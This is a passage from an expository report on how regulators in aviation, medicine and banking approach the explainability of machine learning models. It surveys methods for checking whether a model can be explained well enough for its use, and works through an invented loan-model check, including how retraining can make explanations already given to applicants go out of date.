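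| 1 | AI helps a person obtain information, analyse it or decide | A loan officer sees a score and decides |
| 2 | AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight | The system decides, and an officer can step in |
| 3 | AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time | The system decides alone |

The same neural network could be used at any of these levels, so the level doesn't depend on the learning method, but what people need to know about the network changes with the level. A pilot who receives advice has to decide whether to follow it. At Level 2, she has to notice, possibly within seconds, when the system is about to do something wrong. In EASA's proposed guidance for Level 3, the human may be somewhere else or not present at all, so there could be nobody to read an explanation on a cockpit display.

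EASA's concept paper for Levels 1 and 2 separates the explanations that users need during operation from those that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need before or after it. Explanations for users must be understandable, relevant, sufficiently detailed and timely. The system should also monitor whether its inputs are within the conditions it was designed for. The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues support this objective, since a warning about unusual cases helped people correct the model's mistakes.

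Aviation supervisors also look more closely than banking supervisors at how a model learned. In conventional aircraft software, engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement. Nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network, so EASA wants evidence about the data, the training and how well the network performs on new cases. It calls this *learning assurance*. Such evidence can support confidence in a network that no pilot could follow step by step, but the pilot can't learn from it why the network has just recommended a different route.

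These objectives are being added to the regulatory framework. In 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the AI Act that includes Article 13. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt them to particular areas of aviation.

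In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European pilots' association ECA argues that black boxes are unsuitable if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. ECA also wants investigators to be able to examine a system after a failure. If the inputs and the exact version of the model were kept, investigators could rerun the decision and test what would have changed it. This would meet part of ECA's demand with any class of model, but the demand that people understand the processing itself is much harder for a large network to meet.

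### Medicine: transparency with or without the logic

*Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), a set of nonbinding principles from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts, defines transparency as how clearly the relevant people receive appropriate information about a device. This includes its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A manufacturer can therefore be transparent about a neural network whose logic nobody can state, as long as it explains what the network is for, how well it works and where it is likely to fail.

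Information about performance wouldn't necessarily have exposed the fault in the pneumonia model, though, because its predictions matched the hospital records.

American law puts more weight on the software's logic when deciding which software counts as a medical device. Since 2016, it has exempted some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. A short scoring system can meet this condition more easily than a neural network. But the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a network that looks for tumours in brain scans can't qualify, however easy it is to explain.

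## Methods for checking a learning method against an application's requirements

Supervisors mostly leave banks to show that a model is explainable enough for its use. Since about 2020, researchers have published several methods for doing this, most of them questionnaires, checklists or tables. The methods differ in what the bank must know beforehand, and few have been properly tested.

### Finding out what people need

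A bank can't check a model against its explainability requirements until someone has stated them. In *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists. One worked on creditworthiness and loan losses, in a team that often restricted its models so that it could derive explanations from them. Customers usually preferred the restricted models, despite some loss of predictive power. Vogelsang and Borg noticed that researchers study how to explain models and decisions, but nobody specifies which situations demand an explanation. Four interviews are too few to show how common this is. Still, a team that knows only that customers like explanations can't tell when a model is explainable enough.

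*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* proposes starting with the situation. The bank describes who will receive the explanation, what harm the system could do, what the law requires and whether the system needs explanations to work well. It then looks at the available techniques, and finally chooses how detailed its local and global explanations should be by weighing their benefits against seven costs:

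- designing the explanations;
- losing accuracy;
- storing a record of each decision;
- revealing trade secrets;
- conflicting with other aims, such as security;
- having less freedom to decide differently in future;
- slowing down innovation.

Since most of these are hard to quantify, the bank can score them as low, medium or high. The result can vary between applications within one bank. Detecting money laundering might justify a less explainable model than lending would, because catching slightly more criminal transfers would be very valuable and a published explanation could help criminals avoid detection.

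*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* argues for the method but does not test it. One weakness of the method is that the costs and benefits fall on different people. The bank pays for an explanation that mainly helps the refused applicant, so a bank that weighs the costs against the benefits itself has a reason to overstate the costs.

*AI Explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) has a table that lists, for each type of person and occasion, the purpose of the explanation, when the person needs it, whether it should be local or global, and some candidate techniques. A regulator who has to approve a system needs a global explanation before anyone uses the system. An expert such as a doctor needs explanations when making a decision, so a technique that takes a minute or two may be too slow.

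The table is less helpful for choosing between techniques. For someone affected by a prediction, such as a mortgage applicant, it lists interpretable models and two attribution techniques, but not counterfactuals. That may suit an applicant who wants to challenge the decision, the purpose given in the table, but not one who wants to know what to change. McDermid and colleagues call the table illustrative and say it doesn't produce a unique answer. They based their list of purposes on their work with developers, companies and regulators, and recommend further studies to confirm it.

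### Describing what a technique can do

In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) start from the explainability technique and describe it with a 36-item fact sheet. Nine items are functional, such as which model classes the technique works with. Ten concern its operation, including the intended audience. Eleven cover usability, such as whether a person could act on the explanation. Four cover safety, including whether explanations leak the model or its training data. The last two record tests with people and experiments that don't involve people. The sheet can also describe a model that is readable without an added technique. It gives no overall score or pass mark.

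A bank can learn from their completed sheet for LIME that the method explains only single predictions, that its explanations aren't causal, and that they don't show an applicant how far to change anything. The sheet also records a difference between the algorithm and its standard software. By default, the software sorts each number into a range, such as an age between 15 and 18, and creates its variants from these ranges. To run the model on a variant, it then has to pick an exact number at random from each range. This makes the explanations less stable, and a bank that had read only a description of the algorithm could easily miss this difference.

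Sokol and Flach hoped to validate and revise their list with feedback from its users, so the completed sheet illustrates how to use the list but doesn't test it. They didn't measure whether people who use fact sheets choose better techniques.

Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, object that the fact sheets mix properties of a technique with the needs of its users. For example, whether an explanation is too complex depends on who reads it. They instead use one card for the technique and another for a particular person's needs and constraints. A data scientist fills in the second card using a questionnaire about what the person wants to do with the explanation, how much time she has to read it, and whether an approximation of the model is acceptable.

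An expert then matches the cards by hand and writes down the reasons and the remaining risks. Vermeire and colleagues found no general rule for the matching, since one property can serve several needs and one need can depend on several properties. Without a rule, two experts could fill in identical cards and recommend different techniques, but a validator can at least challenge their written reasons. By 2021, Vermeire and colleagues had refined the needs card on actual cases but had not yet shown their recommendations to the people concerned.

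Their questionnaire also includes the question of whether an inherently transparent model is an option. This may be the most important question, because if the answer is yes, the bank may not need a separate explanation technique. It is easy to overlook when the task is to choose a technique.

### Turning answers into limits on the model

Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, went further and used people's answers to decide what form the model should take. Learning classifier systems search for a set of if-then rules. Each rule covers some of the possible inputs and has its own small model, such as a linear one. To make a prediction, the system combines the rules that match the input.

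Heider and colleagues wrote seven questions for the people who would have to live with such a model. They concern:

- how much explanation each group wants;
- how much people within a group differ;
- how many rules the model may contain;
- how complicated a rule's conditions may be;
- how complicated its conclusions may be;
- whether anyone needs to know why training drew the boundary of a rule where it did;
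- what else people want to know about the training.

Researchers tried the questions at REHAU, a German manufacturer that wanted a system to recommend machine settings for making plastic edge bands. After a pilot interview with a director, they interviewed four employees for about 45 minutes each. The acceptable number of rules depended heavily on the job. For machine operators, the whole model could be as large as necessary, but no more than about four rules should apply at once. Process engineers would want to study the whole model, so it should have at most 15 to 20 rules. The data scientists considered 30 to 100 rules highly complex.

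The operators' limit resembles a limit on the length of a path through a decision tree, and the engineers' limit resembles a limit on the number of leaves. A bank can build both into the learning method before it has any data.

The interviewees agreed that nobody at the factory needed to know why training had placed a rule's boundaries where it did, but they thought people would want to know where the data came from and who had selected the inputs. This supports the view that, at least in this factory, the data matters more to most people than the mechanics of training.

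The evidence is thin, though. None of the four employees was working as an operator at the time. Two had been operators earlier, and all four gave their impressions of what operators want. Heider and colleagues interviewed them before anyone had built the system, so they couldn't test whether an operator can follow four rules at once.

### Six criteria for high-risk uses

Late in 2025, Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, proposed a method based on the EU's AI Act. They reduced an existing list of 17 properties of explanations to six criteria:

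- faithfulness;
- robustness, so that a tiny change in the input doesn't overturn the explanation;
- intuitiveness, for people without special knowledge;
- verifiability, so that an expert can compare the explanation with what she knows;
- actionability, so that somebody can use it to change the result or the model;
- scalability, so that a computer can produce it in reasonable time for a large model.

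The user enters the application and the role of the person who needs the explanation, and gets a list of the criteria that matter most. Faithfulness is always included. Loans count as "access to rights or resources", for which the priorities are verifiability and actionability. The method adds intuitiveness for an applicant who wants to change the decision, robustness for a bank that wants to check decisions against its own expertise, and scalability for an auditor. A bank that needs explanations for all three roles therefore ends up with all six criteria, so the method narrows the choice only if the bank applies it to one role at a time.

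Krutský and colleagues demonstrated the method on a camera system that looks for students cheating in exams. They did not test it on users, but their example shows how a requirement can affect the choice of model. If a single network classified the video directly, the school might only get pictures that highlight important pixels. If the system first extracted facial features and a second model classified those, the school could get counterfactual explanations in terms of the features.

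### Whether the criteria depend on the use

All these methods assume that different uses need different explanations. Liao, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption with two surveys in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022). They asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers with investing experience to rate the importance of twelve criteria from 1 to 5. Each person rated the criteria separately for several purposes, such as auditing a model or using it to help with a decision. The table shows the combined averages for some of the criteria.

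| Criterion | Help with a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Is true to the model | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Shows how certain the model is | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| States its own limitations | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Covers everything the model uses | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Is easy to understand | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Helps the person decide what to do next | 3.97 | 3.34 |

Completeness differs most, by almost a full point. This fits the loan example, where the officer is reviewing one application and the validator is responsible for the whole model. People also gave high ratings to explanations that show the model's uncertainty and state their own limitations. Krutský and colleagues treat uncertainty as part of faithfulness and have no separate criterion for an explanation's limitations, so a bank that used only their six criteria could overlook both.

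The experts' ratings varied with the purpose but not significantly with the application, which was a loan, an investment, a hiring decision, a diagnosis or a criminal's risk of reoffending. Each expert saw only one application, so there were only about seven experts for each, and the survey could easily have missed a real difference. The result therefore doesn't show that a bank can copy a hospital's criteria. The purposes also didn't include that of a refused applicant who wants to know what to change. The ratings are opinions, and Liao and colleagues note that they may not match how people behave when they use explanations.

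Liao and colleagues suggest scoring a technique on each criterion, weighting each score by the criterion's rating for the purpose, and adding up the results. But with their twelve weights for auditing, an explanation that scored zero for faithfulness and full marks for everything else would get 89% of the maximum. It would rank above one that scored 80% on every criterion, although the auditor would learn nothing true about the model from it. A bank would do better to set a minimum for each essential requirement and use a weighted sum only to choose among the techniques that pass.

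### A worked check for a loan model

The following example check uses invented models and pass marks. It draws on several of the methods and adds a step they mostly leave out, deciding what sort of evidence would answer each question.

The bank first has to turn its requirements into statements that a model can fail:

- The applicant's letter says how far each piece of her data raised or lowered her score compared with the average applicant.
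- The letter names one or two changes that would have got her the loan, and they concern things she can change. Sokol and Flach give the example of paying back a loan, as opposed to being a different age.
- Applicants who read the letter can say what they would have to do.
- The validator can describe the effect of every input and would find a strange rule that affects only a few applicants.
- The loan officer notices at least seven in ten wrong scores and questions no more than one in ten correct ones.

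The first candidate is the linear model, the small loan rule with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points and approval at 6. The second is a forest of 100 trees that averages the trees' numerical outputs. The third is a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units, explained with SHAP. The forest and the network use 30 inputs each. If they used only the same four yes/no facts as the linear model, the bank could list all sixteen cases for any of the models, and most of the differences between them would disappear.

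| Requirement | Linear model | Forest | Network with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of each piece of data | Follows from the method: yes | Follows from the method: yes, because the trees average | Measure the trained model |
| One or two possible changes | Measure the trained model | Measure the trained model | Measure the trained model |
| Applicants understand the letter | Test with people | Test with people | Test with people |
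| Review of the whole model | Follows from the method: yes | Measure the trained model | Follows from the method: no |
| Officer notices wrong scores | Test with people | Test with people | Test with people |

To measure the effect of each piece of data, the bank can use SHAP values, which it can compute exactly for the first two models if it treats the inputs as independent. It wouldn't be guaranteed exact values for a forest whose trees vote, so "random forest" isn't a precise enough description of the method. For the network, it could estimate each explanation ten times with different random samples and count how often the order of the most important inputs changes.

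Whether a refused applicant has a realistic way to get the loan depends on the trained model, even when that model is linear. Applicants can't undo a past default, and those who have defaulted can reach 6 points only with a high income, a stable job and a home. An applicant with a default and none of these would need three changes, so the rule fails the requirement for one of the nine kinds of applicant it refuses.

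For the other two models, the bank has to search for changes that would have got an applicant the loan. Suppose that 20 of the 30 inputs are yes/no facts that an applicant can change. Trying each change alone and each pair of changes takes 210 runs of the model per applicant, or 210,000 runs for 1,000 past refusals. The bank can then count how many of these applicants had a way to get the loan. SHAP doesn't help with this. The network might do better than the linear model, since it has more inputs through which an applicant could improve her score.

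The bank could send a letter in the same format whichever model it used. One test could then show whether applicants understand the format, as long as the test letters contain typical examples from each model.

The validator's requirement separates the candidates most clearly. The linear model has four weights and a threshold, and she can check all sixteen cases. The network will have 30 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 × 1 = 13,100 connections, so the bank knows before training that nobody will be able to read them. SHAP explains single decisions, but those explanations don't amount to a review of the whole model. The forest is harder to judge in advance. If the bank limits each tree to six questions per applicant, the forest can have up to 6,400 leaves, but it may turn out much smaller. If every tree ended up with a single question, the validator could read the forest as an additive model.

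The bank would need to test whether loan officers notice wrong scores, because the method's properties alone can't settle this. An officer using the linear model can redo the addition, but in the apartment experiments people who saw a model's weights were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes. The bank could take 200 old applications, plant a typing error in 20 so that the score comes out wrong, and randomly assign its officers to the three models. A further group for each model would see only the scores. To pass, the officers using a model would have to notice at least 14 of the 20 wrong scores on average and question no more than 18 of the 180 correct ones.

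This test uses the real task and the people who do it. Sokol and Flach distinguish such tests from simplified tasks with members of the public and from measurements without people. Asking the officers to predict the model's output would take fewer resources, but Liao and colleagues cite research that found such tests to be poor predictors of whether explanations help with real tasks.

The network fails these requirements unless the bank replaces the full review with tests of particular suspicions. The forest remains a candidate if it is small enough to read. The linear model does well except for one kind of applicant, but it might be much less accurate than the others. The bank would have to measure accuracy separately, and might then look for a compromise, such as an additive model with more inputs.

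### How such checks go wrong

A vague requirement can easily lead to a meaningless result. Suppose the bank had written only that the applicant should learn which data counted. If the loan rule is stored as a tree, her home counts according to SHAP, even though the tree refuses her without checking her home. Unless the bank specifies which sense of "counted" it means, it can call almost any explanation satisfactory.

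People may also be unable to say what they need without seeing an example. In the pilot interview at REHAU, the questions about rules made little sense until Heider and colleagues sketched what such a model might look like. They then showed an example model and an example rule in all the main interviews. A bank could likewise show loan officers a mock-up of the screen before asking how much detail they want.

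A completed checklist can also be mistaken for evidence. Sokol and Flach made their fact sheets self-reported and flexible because they feared that a compulsory standard would slow down research. In their LIME sheet, they state openly that nobody had studied whether LIME gives similar explanations for similar cases. A careful reader will take this as a warning, but a bank in a hurry may notice only that the box is filled in. Sokol and Flach also believe that a list like theirs could have prevented some of the problems that other researchers later found in LIME. This is plausible, but the only support they offer is the completed sheet.

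One remedy is to have someone else challenge the answers. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* describes an approach taken from offshore oil rigs. The operator lists everything that could go wrong and argues that its precautions are sufficient, and an independent body looks for flaws in the argument. Once they agree on the precautions, these become binding, and the regulator can check whether the operator follows them. For less risky systems, an internal committee could replace the independent body. In a bank, the validator could ask whether each "yes" on the list rests on a proof, a measurement or a test with people, and ask to see that evidence.

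Even a thorough check can go out of date, because banks retrain their models. Suppose the bank retrains its linear model on newer data. The model now gives 3 points for no past default, 3 for a high income, 1 for a stable job and 1 for owning a home, and still approves at 6. In spring, the bank correctly told the refused applicant that a stable job would have got her the loan. In autumn she applies again with a stable job, scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and is refused again.

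*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* lists this problem among the costs of explanations, because anyone who gives a reason implicitly commits to applying the same rule next time. The bank could honour its letters for some months, or at least say in them that the model may change.

The retrained model also fails one of the requirements much more often. Someone with a past default can now score at most 5 points, so no change she could make would get her the loan. This affects eight of the twelve kinds of applicant that the new rule refuses. Because the learning method is the same and the validator can read the new model as easily as the old one, only a new measurement would reveal the problem.

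Vermeire and colleagues ask in their questionnaire whether the explanation for a case should stay the same when the model changes. Sokol and Flach would ideally like explanations of the same case to be comparable across training runs, so that they reflect the world and not the accidents of one model. That makes sense for a scientist who studies why people default, but it could harm the refused applicant. If the new model refuses her for a different reason, a faithful explanation has to change too.

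McDermid and colleagues suggest that a system's owners should keep updating the written argument for its safety after approval, using explanations of the system's most critical predictions. The bank could automate much of this for the loan model. After each retraining, it could run the past year's applications through the new model, count the changed decisions, and repeat the search for ways to reverse each refusal. It would have to repeat the test with loan officers less often, mainly when their screen changes or the model starts to make a different kind of mistake.
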